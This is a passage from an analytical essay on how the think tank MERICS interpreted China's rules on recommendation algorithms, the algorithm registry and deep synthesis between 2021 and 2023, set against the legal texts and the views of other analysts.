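# How MERICS read China's rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, 2021 to 2023

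## MERICS, the Chinese internet regulator and the position in 2021

Between 2021 and 2023, China adopted three sets of binding rules on artificial intelligence. The Algorithm Provisions cover recommendation algorithms, the software that selects, ranks or pushes content, products or tasks to users. The Deep Synthesis Provisions cover synthetic media, including deepfakes. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using AI and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The Interim Measures cover generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led all three. It also built an algorithm registry, where providers of certain algorithms must record how the algorithms work and how they use them.

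The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin that studies contemporary China and its relations with Europe, commented on China's rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI as they appeared. Its analysts argued that the rules served political control and also gave the public real protection. By 2023 they thought China's industrial ambitions were also shaping the rules and had softened the latest ones.

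### MERICS and its briefing

The *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021), published by the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, called MERICS the largest European think tank focused on China. Most of its money comes from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation. According to MERICS's *Advisory Board* page, the foundation was the sole funder from 2013 to 2018, and the institute looked for public and private co-funders from 2019 to 2023. In 2023 the foundation still provided 66 percent of a budget of about €3.5 million, by MERICS's account. The share fell to 52.6 percent in 2024, when MERICS's *Transparency* page also listed several German ministries, the European Commission and British government departments as sponsors, along with 24 private-sector members. MERICS states that clients, partners and members have no influence on its research results.

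China sanctioned MERICS on 22 March 2021, in retaliation for sanctions the EU had imposed that day on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) named ten individuals and four entities, including MERICS, and accused them of harming China's sovereignty and maliciously spreading "lies and disinformation". It barred the individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted those on the list and associated institutions from doing business with China. MERICS (2021) regretted the decision and rejected the allegations. China lifted the sanctions on members of the European Parliament in 2025, but Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) listed MERICS among those still under restrictions.

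In a report published three months after China sanctioned it, MERICS accepted that Chinese concern about AI ethics is genuine. This suggests that it was willing to give Beijing some credit despite the sanctions and its European government sponsors. Still, MERICS writes for European policymakers and has a stake in the relationship it describes, so there is reason to check its readings against the legal texts and other analysts' work.

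MERICS published much of its commentary on the rules in China Essentials, its regular news briefing. The January 2022 issue, *China's dynamic zero strategy + Kazakhstan + Algorithm rules*, has the usual layout. Items open with "The facts", followed by "What to watch" and then "MERICS analysis", a quotation from a named analyst. A list of sources follows, which for the item on algorithms includes the CAC's Chinese text and an English translation.

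Only the quotation is attributed to a named analyst, and it is safest to read it as that analyst's opinion. The unsigned parts are mostly reporting but include some assessment. For instance, the item on algorithms under "The facts" describes the new rules as the world's most ambitious attempt so far to regulate such technology.

### Why an internet-content regulator came to govern AI

The CAC began as a propaganda office. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces it to May 2011, when the State Council (China's cabinet) set up a State Internet Information Office to clean up the internet and manage online news and government propaganda. In 2014 the office merged with the staff of a new Communist Party group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and the State Council gave it authority over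 online content across the country. Since 2018 it has formally been "a single institution with two nameplates", one for the party and one for the state, and it is directly under the party's Central Committee. Its director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy director of the party's Central Propaganda Department.

The CAC was not an obvious regulator of AI. *Information control 2.0* (Alsabah, 2016), a MERICS study published five years before the first AI rules, described an agency that firmly controlled censorship but little else. Its job advertisements asked mainly for people with at least two years' experience in propaganda work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was responsible for industrial policy for information technology, and on artificial intelligence the CAC did little more than post reports on its website.

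The Cybersecurity Law of 2016, followed by the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, widened the internet regulator's remit from content to security and data. In July 2021 the regulator opened a surprise review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi's share sale in New York. A year later it fined the company $1.2 billion.

The other change was in how AI was used. Recommendation algorithms had come to determine which news and videos people saw, and deepfakes were a kind of online content. Both fell within the authority the CAC had held since 2014. According to DigiChina, the agency's power to write rules on its own remained unclear outside online content and cross-border data transfers. This probably mattered, because the CAC had a clearer legal basis for regulating AI where it involved online content.

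The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was competing with other state bodies over AI governance. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compared three approaches (Sheehan, 2022). By his account, the CAC wrote binding rules focused on public opinion, a think tank under the industry ministry was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI", and the Ministry of Science and Technology relied on ethical guidelines and on companies to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought the CAC had the clear upper hand because its approach was the most mature and it had the most bureaucratic weight. He did not expect it to lead in every area, and suggested that rules for self-driving cars or medical AI might give the industry ministry an opening.

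The CAC's rules came in the following order. The dates up to March 2022 are from Inside Privacy's *China Takes the Lead on Regulating Novel Technologies*.

- **27 August 2021:** the CAC publishes the draft Algorithm Provisions.
- **4 January 2022:** the CAC and three other bodies release the final text.
- **28 January 2022:** the CAC publishes the draft Deep Synthesis Provisions.
- **1 March 2022:** the Algorithm Provisions take effect, and with them the duty to file with the algorithm registry.
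- **November 2022:** the CAC and its partners issue the final Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force from 10 January 2023.
- **11 April 2023:** the CAC publishes draft measures on generative AI.
- **July 2023:** the final Interim Measures appear, in force from 15 August 2023.

### What MERICS thought in June 2021

On 24 June 2021, two months before the first of these drafts, the MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati published *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a long report on AI ethics in China. (The PDF edition's title has "interests" instead of "incentives".) The report is the best record of MERICS's views at a time when China had many documents on AI ethics but hardly any law.

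Arcesati (2021) opened *Lofty principles, conflicting interests* by arguing that central ministries, city governments, companies, academics and the public all shape China's AI policy, contrary to the common view that it comes entirely from the top. The science ministry's committee on AI governance had seven members, two of them executives of the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. Universities and companies helped to write the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, and an industry alliance drew up a self-discipline pledge the same year. Ordinary people had some effect too. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for making facial recognition a condition of entry, and won. Lawmakers and standard-setters then tightened the rules on biometric data, which Arcesati thought was no coincidence.

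She also qualified the claim by saying that Beijing oversees the whole debate and keeps it within the party-state's goals. Her evidence seems strongest for the writing of principles, in which companies and scholars took part. It is thinner for binding rules, where it consists mostly of cases in which officials acted some time after a public outcry. Sheehan's account supports the idea that many actors were involved, but the ones he describes are mainly government agencies competing for the leadership's favour, and one of them was clearly ahead.

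The second claim is about the gap between principles and enforceable rules. In 2017 the State Council promised in its national AI plan an initial system of laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030. At first, mostly declarations followed. The science ministry issued eight principles for "responsible AI" in 2019, and Baidu, Tencent and Megvii each published its own code. Arcesati found that few companies had any procedure for carrying out such a code. Megvii had an ethics committee, but one of its listed international members said he had never joined.

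The gap was narrower in health care. Health regulators and other government bodies had issued a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria, some of them for medical devices that use deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. But MERICS pointed out that officials treated medical AI as equipment to certify for safety, which left questions such as bias against particular groups of patients largely unaddressed.

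Arcesati thought the gap was wider in China than elsewhere, though not unique to it, and her explanation is the part of the report that matters most for MERICS's later comments. The government was promoting ethical AI while using AI for mass surveillance, including to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. Several companies that took part in the ethics debate had been linked to software for tracking Uighurs. Arcesati argued that the party leadership sees no contradiction in this, because it ranks national security and social stability above privacy, transparency and individual rights. An official with these priorities can sincerely want to protect most citizens from harmful products and also approve of surveillance against a group he regards as a threat.

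This reading risks explaining too much, because almost any rule will confirm it if protective rules count as evidence of sincere concern and controlling rules as evidence of the party's priorities. But Arcesati's argument can be tested. If stability ranks first, protective rules should restrain companies but not the state. She already saw this pattern in data protection, where the emerging regime limited what companies could collect but left the government "nearly unrestrained power" to use citizens' data for policing. The draft Personal Information Protection Law formally applied to government bodies, but she expected it to change little for them because they could always invoke national security or the public interest.

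Arcesati's advice to Europe also starts from the view that Chinese government actors put political interests above ethical ones. MERICS still recommended engagement, because China was too important in AI research and international standards bodies to ignore, and some Chinese principles closely resembled the EU's own guidelines. It advised Europe to set ethical standards for joint research and use export controls to keep its technology out of surveillance systems. The approach depends on whether Europeans can deal with Chinese scholars separately from the state. Arcesati was fairly hopeful that they could. She thought many scholars sincerely wanted AI to benefit people, and warned against treating every Chinese research project as an instrument of policy.

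### The ZAO case

The report describes an episode from August 2019 that bears directly on the later rules. A Chinese app called ZAO let users put their own faces into film and television scenes. It spread quickly, and users protested almost immediately about privacy and copyright. Regulators told the app's parent company to take corrective action, and the messaging service WeChat restricted some access to the app, citing security risks.

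In November 2019 the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video, in force from 1 January 2020. The central duty, according to China Services Info's *China issues regulation for online audio, video services*, is that providers and users must conspicuously mark any audio or video they publish that has been altered with technologies such as deep learning or virtual reality. The rules also ban fake news made with these techniques. If a user spreads rumours this way, the provider must publish a correction and report the matter to the authorities. China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2020) places this duty in Article 13. Reuters' *China announces new rules for online video and audio content* (2019) reported that a breach could be a criminal offence.

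MERICS presented this as public pressure leading to regulation, but said only that the rules came "apparently" in reaction to ZAO. The order of events fits this reading, and so does a later account from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), in which face-swap videos caught the public's attention and led regulators to consider the threat of deepfakes. But Carnegie traces these concerns through the bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020, so ZAO may have hastened a rule that officials already had in mind.

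The new duties on deepfakes did not quite address what the public had complained about, a mismatch Arcesati did not dwell on. ZAO's users were angry about what a company might do with their faces. The duties dealt with labels, fake news and rumours, which are a content regulator's traditional business, and made platforms do the checking, much as Chinese censorship had done for years. The public still gained something from the rule, because labels protect viewers from deception.

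The labelling rule was also narrow, covering only online audio and video. In June 2021 nobody outside the government could know whether binding rules for AI more generally would follow the principles, or how soon. It was also unclear whether such rules would bind only companies that serve the public or extend to the police and other state bodies whose use of AI worried Arcesati most. She expected China's approach to emerge from dealings among many interested parties and did not predict its form. The CAC published its first draft nine weeks later.

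## The rules on recommendation algorithms, 2021 to 2022

The CAC issued the draft Algorithm Provisions alone, in 30 articles, and took comments until 26 September 2021. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) gives the English text. On 31 December, the CAC and three other bodies signed the final Algorithm Provisions, which had 35 articles. Creemers and Webster (2022) translated the final text in *Translation* and listed the main changes.

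### A news app and a magazine article

According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), the rules began with a dispute over Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 Toutiao was China's most popular news app. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app simply matched readers with what interested them and needed no editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary. A year later the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Within two days the app had replaced its default feed of social news with a channel that promoted the party's narratives. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

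Sheehan thinks regulators acted mainly because Toutiao let an algorithm decide which stories to feature, when the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that decision. He acknowledges that they had other reasons, such as misleading medical advertisements and vulgar content. In December 2019 the CAC told platforms to use their algorithms to present "positive" information and to adjust lists of hot topics by hand. A year later the party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms as a subject for legislation.

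The clause on workers has a different origin. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98 percent of the food delivery market, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights. The article caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told delivery platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. A month later, the draft Algorithm Provisions included a clause on algorithms that assign work. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article was the reason for the clause. Their account is better evidence of public influence than MERICS had for the ZAO case, where it relied mostly on the order of events.

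### What the Algorithm Provisions require

Article 2 covers algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. The rules therefore apply to shopping sites and ride-hailing services as well as news feeds.

Under Article 6, providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting content in line with official views. Article 11 requires such content to appear on front pages, in hot searches and rankings, and in pop-up windows. Article 10 forbids companies from basing recommendations on unlawful or harmful keywords. Under Article 13, providers of online news need a permit, may carry news only from state-approved sources, and may not generate fake news.

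Other articles deal with how companies treat their customers. Article 8 bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 21 bans "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices and other terms of sale based on a customer's tastes or buying habits. Paul Triolo explained in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that companies had been charging more to returning customers and to people with expensive phones.

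Article 17 contains the main user rights. A company must let users either switch recommendations off or choose ones that do not target their personal characteristics. Users can also select or delete the tags in their profiles. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, the company must explain it.

The rules have separate articles on minors, the elderly and workers. Companies may not push minors content that could harm their health or encourage unsafe behaviour, or use recommendations to get them addicted to the internet (Article 18). They must consider the needs of the elderly, for example in travel and medical care, and watch for fraud against them (Article 19). Companies that dispatch workers must protect their rights to pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that set orders, pay, hours and rewards (Article 20).

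The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $16,000) and a temporary suspension of information updates. These penalties apply only to some articles, including those on addictive design and on switching recommendations off. For others, Article 32 leaves penalties to other laws. The rules set no specific fine for breaching the duty to promote official values or the duty to protect delivery riders.

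### What changed after the draft

The industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued the final text jointly with the CAC, which kept overall coordination. Sheehan thinks the market regulator probably asked for the new Article 15, which forbids companies from using algorithms for monopolistic conduct or to obstruct competitors. The draft had a shorter ban on improper competition. The final text also added the article on the elderly, the news permit and the ban on fake news, and raised the maximum fine from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan.

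The draft already included the article on workers, as Article 17, though Sheehan at one point lists it among the additions. The final version added the specific rights to pay, rest and holidays.

The final text protects individual users less than the draft did. It dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Users can choose or delete their tags but not revise them, as the draft would have allowed. The draft also gave users a right to demand an explanation and a remedy, while the final text only requires the company to explain itself and bear liability under the law. The final text encourages companies to make rankings more transparent, which the draft would have required.

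The changes to the draft were also mixed on control. The final version moved "socialist core values" from the end of Article 1's list of purposes to near the front, but it dropped the fine that the draft had attached to Article 11, on approved content in prominent places.

### The MERICS item of January 2022

MERICS gave the draft almost no attention in its briefing. The first issue after the draft, *"Common prosperity" + US-China climate talks + Education reforms*, updated on 10 September 2021, only linked to a CNBC report on it. The late September issue did not mention it, and the 7 October issue linked to a Caixin report on a three-year plan to regulate algorithms. *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, by the MERICS analysts von Carnap and Tan, mentioned the same plan in passing. This lack of attention is a little surprising, given how highly MERICS rated the final rules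 four months later.

MERICS covered the rules in China Essentials on 13 January 2022, with the headline "China's new algorithm rules break regulatory ground globally". Under "The facts", it described them as a way to tighten official oversight of technology companies. It also called them the world's most ambitious attempt of their kind and noted that governments and civil society everywhere worry about platforms' influence through the content they push to users.

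"What to watch" predicted a heavy impact on consumer internet firms. Regulators wanted to give users "and the state" more control over how personal data shapes what people see, from the news on Toutiao to the products on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Companies would have to let users view and disable the keywords in their profiles. MERICS added that abusive practices, such as price discrimination and the creation and spread of fake news and deepfakes, "will be banned".

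Arcesati, who wrote the June 2021 report, made the quoted judgement. She advised EU regulators to watch closely as China "outruns them" in difficult areas of AI governance. In her view, the rules show how the party is subtly extending its grip on society through technology better than the "much-hyped social credit system" does. That system is a set of government records and blacklists meant to make people and companies obey the law. Recommendation algorithms can nudge opinion and behaviour, and she thought Beijing clearly meant to use the rules for that. But she also thought the EU could learn from parts of them. She saw the rules as a concrete attempt to deal with the effects of automated decisions on consumer welfare, social cohesion and workers' rights, and thought other large polities could build on them.

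The statement about deepfakes is wrong. Article 9 requires a platform that finds unlabelled synthetic content to label it, and the content may then continue to circulate. Article 13 bans generating fake news, but it seems to apply only to providers of news services. A labelled face-swap in a comedy clip was therefore allowed, provided it broke no other law. The item's sources include an article from the news site Rest of World headlined "China steps up efforts to ban deepfakes. Will it work?", which may explain the error. China still relies on labels, and rules in force since September 2025 require visible or embedded identifiers on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

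### Control and protection in the text

Arcesati's main point, that the rules combine political control with real protection, is better supported. The table sorts the main articles by primary purpose.

| Purpose | Articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly control | 6, 11 | Official values in recommendations and prominent places |
| Mostly control | 13 | News permits, approved news sources, no fake news |
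| Mostly control | 23, 24, 27 | Grading, filing and security assessment, with special attention to services that can affect public opinion |
| Both | 9 | Labels on synthetic content; removal and reporting of unlawful content |
| Both | 10 | No unlawful or harmful keywords in user profiles |
| Both | 14 | No fake accounts or likes, no manipulated rankings |
| Both | 18 | Protection of minors, including from content that violates "social morals" |
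| Mostly protection | 8, 21 | No addictive design, no unreasonable price differences |
| Mostly protection | 15 | No unfair treatment of competitors |
| Mostly protection | 16, 17, 22 | Disclosure, user choice, complaints |
| Mostly protection | 19, 20 | The elderly and platform workers |

More rows concern protection, but the number of rows is a poor measure of how much each purpose matters, because Article 6 applies to everything a recommendation service does. The purposes can also be closely tied, as Articles 14 and 11 show. Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate hot searches or influence online opinion, which protects users from paid-for trends. Yet Article 11 requires companies to intervene in the same hot-search lists to show approved content, which is also manipulation but serves the official line.

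The text also supports what Arcesati wrote about data protection in 2021, that Chinese rules restrain companies much more than the state. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University and one of the DigiChina experts, pointed out that the draft was not meant to cover government bodies' own use of algorithms. Sheehan likewise concluded that the final rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. Article 29 comes closest to an exception, since it requires officials to keep confidential the personal information and trade secrets they learn during inspections.

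MERICS read many Chinese policies of the period this way. Its issue of 10 September 2021 described school reforms both as relief for parents and as a way to instil loyalty to the party. People outside MERICS saw the same mixture in the algorithm rules. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told China Economic Review that the rules reflected some of Chinese society's biggest concerns, including content control, ageing and anti-competitive behaviour. Sheehan's account of the rules' origins also fits this reading, since he traced the content clauses to the party's worries about Toutiao and the labour clause to public anger.

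### Social credit and the lessons for Europe

Arcesati gave little argument for her comparison with social credit. The best support for it comes from Creemers, who observed in 2021 that China already had censorship, which removes information, and propaganda, which supplies it. The draft also covered ranking, the order in which people see things. Ranking matters more as the amount of content grows, and users are unlikely to notice it, which fits Arcesati's word "subtle". But the party already had some control over rankings before these rules, as the CAC had told platforms in 2019 to put approved content in their lists of hot topics. The Algorithm Provisions turned this into a fuller system with filing and inspections.

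China was early to regulate recommendation algorithms. Barrett (2021) reported in *Beijing's new algorithm laws are a global first* that Kyle Freeman of the consultancy Dezan Shira called the draft the first of its kind globally. The Carnegie Endowment called the EU's Digital Services Act the most direct parallel. The Act requires more transparency and audits of recommendation algorithms, and it was still brand new in December 2022, nine months after the Chinese rules took effect.

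Whether Europe should borrow from them is more contested. Bundtzen (2022), in *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, a critique for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, argued that China was "hijacking" the language of digital governance to tighten its control of online debate. User choice would stay within what the party considers positive. She drew a warning for democracies about any rule that lets a regulator decide which content platforms should promote. (She also quoted the ban on biased user tags, which the final text no longer contains.)

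Her objection is strong against Articles 6 and 11 but weaker against the articles on prices and workers, which a government could copy without the rest. Of the three areas Arcesati praised, social cohesion is the hardest to separate from control. Article 12 encourages companies to adjust their rankings to "prevent or reduce controversies or disputes". Because the party decides which disputes are acceptable, this clause can justify hiding criticism.

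The user rights are easy to separate but may not do much. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, another of the DigiChina experts, used ByteDance's video app Douyin as an example. Tags are only a small part of how Douyin chooses videos. Which videos someone watches, and for how long, matters at least as much, and the company could hardly present that data in a form users could edit. She expected that users' only real option would be to turn personalisation off, and that few would want to.

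### Delivery riders and enforcement

The Friedrich Ebert Foundation (FES), a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, took the most favourable view of the labour clauses. In *China's Regulations on Algorithms* (2023), FES expected the rules to improve platform work by making algorithmic management more transparent and involving "social stakeholders" in the design of algorithms. It thought European policymakers could learn from this. It also saw the rules as part of an effort to make the technology socially acceptable and more effective.

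Article 20 provides less than FES expected. It does not mention unions or consultation, and the duty in Article 16 to publish how an algorithm works is owed to users. Still, the delivery companies reacted. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its public filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Sheehan did not establish whether riders were better off, but his anecdotal evidence suggested that their work was still gruelling and insecure.

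Consultation came later, by other means. In 2025 the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the only legal union federation, ran a campaign of collective bargaining over the algorithms that manage platform workers. Fifteen of the 16 companies the federation had targeted completed negotiations, according to *Workers have a say on digital rules through collective bargaining* (2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. City News Service reported that riders' representatives and Shanghai's internet office took part in changing the algorithm of Taobao's delivery service that year. In April 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines requiring platforms to consult unions and workers' representatives on pay and estimated task times, and to submit to regular audits, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026).

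These steps go well beyond Article 20 and partly vindicate FES. They also suggest that Article 20 alone had not solved the problem, since the leadership was still issuing instructions on it four years later. The bargaining is also limited, as Arcesati's reading would lead one to expect. Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants?* points out that independent organising is unlawful, so riders can negotiate only through the official union. Sheehan says police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes in the years before the *Renwu* article.

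The CAC has enforced the wider rules mainly through campaigns. In the first, from April to December 2022, companies had to assess and correct their own algorithms, and the CAC carried out on-site inspections. A second, from November 2024 to February 2025, took up much the same complaints. According to China Daily, these included delivery times, price discrimination and "information cocoons", feeds that show people only more of the same. Officials needed this second campaign on price discrimination almost three years after Article 21 took effect, which suggests that the ban had not worked well. The best-known court case on the practice dates from 2021, before the ban took effect. The travel site Trip.com had to pay a customer nearly 4,800 yuan, Sixth Tone reported.

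Companies could not safely ignore the rules, even though the fines were small. Creemers had called the draft's maximum fine minimal for online giants, but regulators had harsher measures under other powers, as the three-week block on Toutiao had shown. Von Carnap and Tan put the total fines of the wider crackdown on technology companies at more than $3 billion within about a year.

Less is known about how the clauses on official values have changed what people see. Zhuang Rongwen, in an article that Cowhig (2026) translated, reported that authorities had removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" between 2021 and 2025 and acted against 170 million accounts. His figures show the scale of Chinese content control, but they cover the whole internet and don't count the times a platform moved an approved story up the hot-search list, as Article 11 requires.

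## The algorithm registry and the deep synthesis rules, 2022 to 2023

The Algorithm Provisions also set up the algorithm registry, officially the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System, which gave the CAC a way to learn how recommendation algorithms work. In January 2023 the Deep Synthesis Provisions extended the filing requirement to synthetic media. MERICS analysed the registry soon after the first entries appeared but paid much less attention to the deep synthesis rules.

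### How the registry works

Only services with "public opinion characteristics" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file, meaning services that can influence what people think or get them to act together. The rules gave few specifics about the filing itself. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reconstructed much of the procedure from a user manual on the registry's website, which contains screenshots of the forms. A company has to:

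- name each dataset it used to train the algorithm, whether open-source or its own, and say where the data came from
- say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information
- upload a security self-assessment as a PDF file
- complete further sections, such as "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", which the manual does not show.

A published entry is usually a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". Only the CAC sees the list of training data and the self-assessment.

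The CAC published the first 30 entries on 12 August 2022. They covered algorithms used by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*. McGregor (2022), in *China's big tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms*, called the release unprecedented and described the algorithms as highly valuable trade secrets. The article's headline said that Beijing had exposed "closely guarded details". Sheehan and Du found almost no meaningful detail in the entries.

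Their example is the "hot search" list on Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform. The entry describes how Weibo scores each topic, which amounts to this formula:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

A topic therefore rises when more people search for it, discuss it and share it, and Weibo adjusts the total by how much users interact with it. Sheehan and Du thought that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this. The formula does not show how Weibo measures each kind of popularity or how large the coefficient is. It also has no term for official intervention, although Article 11 of the Algorithm Provisions requires platforms to present approved content in hot searches. Readers cannot tell from the formula whether a topic is at the top because users care about it or because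 Weibo put it there.

### How much the regulator learns

MERICS discussed the registry on 7 September 2022 in *Medical equipment + Cruise ships + Drones*, an issue of its industrial policy briefing, China Industries. The issue of China Essentials it published the next day had no item on the registry.

The unsigned comment in China Industries described two goals for the registry. MERICS wrote that "authorities claim" it will help protect consumers and workers from exploitative algorithms, and that it will also help officials control public discourse by making sure algorithms support censorship and propaganda. MERICS attributed the first goal to the authorities but stated the second as fact, which is a little more sceptical than Arcesati's judgement in January.

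The first 30 entries offer some evidence of both goals. MERICS reported that they included algorithms that set drivers' schedules and routes, and Sheehan and Du noticed that some filings dealt with reducing harm to groups such as migrants who deliver food. Other entries described algorithms that find and remove illegal content, so the registry also covers companies' censorship tools. The security self-assessments would be the best evidence, but they are confidential. Sheehan and Du thought the assessments might deal with control of public expression, given the emphasis of the rules, but could also cover technical matters such as attacks on the algorithms.

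MERICS doubted that the registry would be effective. Companies had to tell the CAC what goes into an algorithm and what comes out, but not how it turns one into the other. MERICS cited a Wall Street Journal report that the filings included confidential business information but fell far short of code or data. Without these, it argued, the CAC could not make sure that companies used only the data they had declared. It also questioned whether the regulator had enough skilled staff to review the algorithms.

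Sheehan and Du's study, published three months later, largely supports this. Companies disclose more than the public entries suggest, but the CAC does not appear to get direct access to the algorithms or the code. The study cites a report that, at a meeting with CAC officials, ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology. Better staff would solve only part of the problem, because even developers often cannot explain why a deep-learning system makes a particular recommendation.

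Sheehan and Du were nonetheless more optimistic than MERICS about what the registry could become. Before it existed, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". With a basic record of the most influential algorithms, they can see where they lack information and have a structure for demanding more. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which observers often called futile but which the government gradually tightened until they served its purposes. Their argument is a good answer to MERICS's doubts about control, but it is less reassuring about protection, because users can do little with the public entries and depend on the CAC to act on the rest.

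China's registry emphasises security, and the government alone decides what counts as a risk. By contrast, "model cards", which researchers at Google and the University of Toronto introduced, are short documents in which AI developers describe a model. They typically report how well the model performs, often for different demographic groups, so that outsiders can look for bias.

Two details in the MERICS item are wrong. MERICS called the publication of the list the first enforcement of the Algorithm Provisions, but the CAC had started its first enforcement campaign in April. MERICS also told foreign companies that any provider using algorithms to curate content must register, but the duty applies only to services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. But the CAC may interpret this condition broadly, since the list included algorithms for planning delivery routes, which have no obvious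 connection with public opinion.

### What the Deep Synthesis Provisions require

The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions on 25 November 2022. The CAC posted them on its website on 11 December (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services*, 2022). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has an English text titled *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

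The deep synthesis rules applied to chatbots as well as deepfakes, because Article 23 specifically includes question-and-answer dialogue. The ministries signed the rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Duties fall on three groups. Providers offer a service to users, "technical supporters" supply the technology behind it, and users make or spread content with it. A face-swapping app shows how the duties fit together:

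1. The provider verifies who the user is, for example through a phone number or identity card. It may not let unverified users publish anything (Article 9).
2. If the user wants to edit someone's face or voice, the provider prompts the user to inform that person and obtain their separate consent (Article 14).
3. The provider reviews what the user enters and what the app produces, with software or by hand. It must act on illegal or "negative" content, report it, and take measures against the user, such as a warning or closing the account (Article 10).
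4. The provider adds a mark that does not interfere with use of the video, and stores logs (Article 16). The Carnegie Endowment describes this kind of mark as a watermark.
5. The provider also adds a conspicuous label telling viewers that the video is synthetic (Article 17). Nobody may remove, alter or hide either mark (Article 18).

Conspicuous labels are required only where the content might confuse or mislead the public. Article 17 lists text and dialogue that imitate a person, synthetic voices, altered faces, realistic virtual scenes, and a general category for services that generate or significantly change content. Other providers must offer users a labelling function and tell them about it. An app that sharpens old photographs would probably only have to offer the optional label.

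Technical supporters must keep training data secure and regularly review their algorithms. They share the duty to prompt users about consent if they offer face or voice editing. Article 15 requires providers and technical supporters to carry out a security assessment, or hire a professional body to do it, for tools that generate or edit faces and voices. The same applies to tools for objects or scenes that might affect national security or "the nation's image". Providers need a further assessment under Article 20 when they launch a product or function that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

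Article 6 forbids providers and users from using deep synthesis to make or spread fake news, a broader ban than the one in the Algorithm Provisions. The text does not define fake news. Under Article 11, a provider that finds someone has used its service to spread false information must refute the rumour and report the matter to the authorities.

Article 6 also bans uses that harm the country's image, the public interest or other people's lawful rights, even if the content is labelled. A clearly labelled parody of a Chinese leader could violate it without deceiving anyone, so the rules go well beyond protecting viewers from deception.

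The consent rule is the clearest protection for individuals, but it is weak. Article 14 requires the provider to prompt the user to get consent, but not to check that the person in the video has agreed. It also does little about the complaint ZAO's users made in 2019, because it mostly refers to existing rules on personal information for companies' own use of faces. Article 12 does at least require providers to set up a complaints channel and publish deadlines for replying.

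The Deep Synthesis Provisions set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws. Authorities can order a company to stop registering new users or updating its content if they find a serious security risk (Article 21). App stores must check that services have completed their filings and security assessments, and must act against those that break the rules, including by removing them (Article 13). Companies must give inspectors technical and data support, but unlike the Algorithm Provisions, the text has no article requiring officials to keep what they learn confidential. This fits Arcesati's view that Chinese rules mainly restrain companies.

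### What MERICS said about deep synthesis

Two issues of MERICS's China Essentials, *A peak into China in 2023* (mid-December 2022) and *End of tech crackdown + Covid policy + Diplomatic repackaging* (19 January 2023), did not mention the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The January omission is somewhat surprising because the rules had taken effect nine days earlier, and the issue's lead story argued that Beijing was ending its crackdown on technology companies while establishing continuous control over them.

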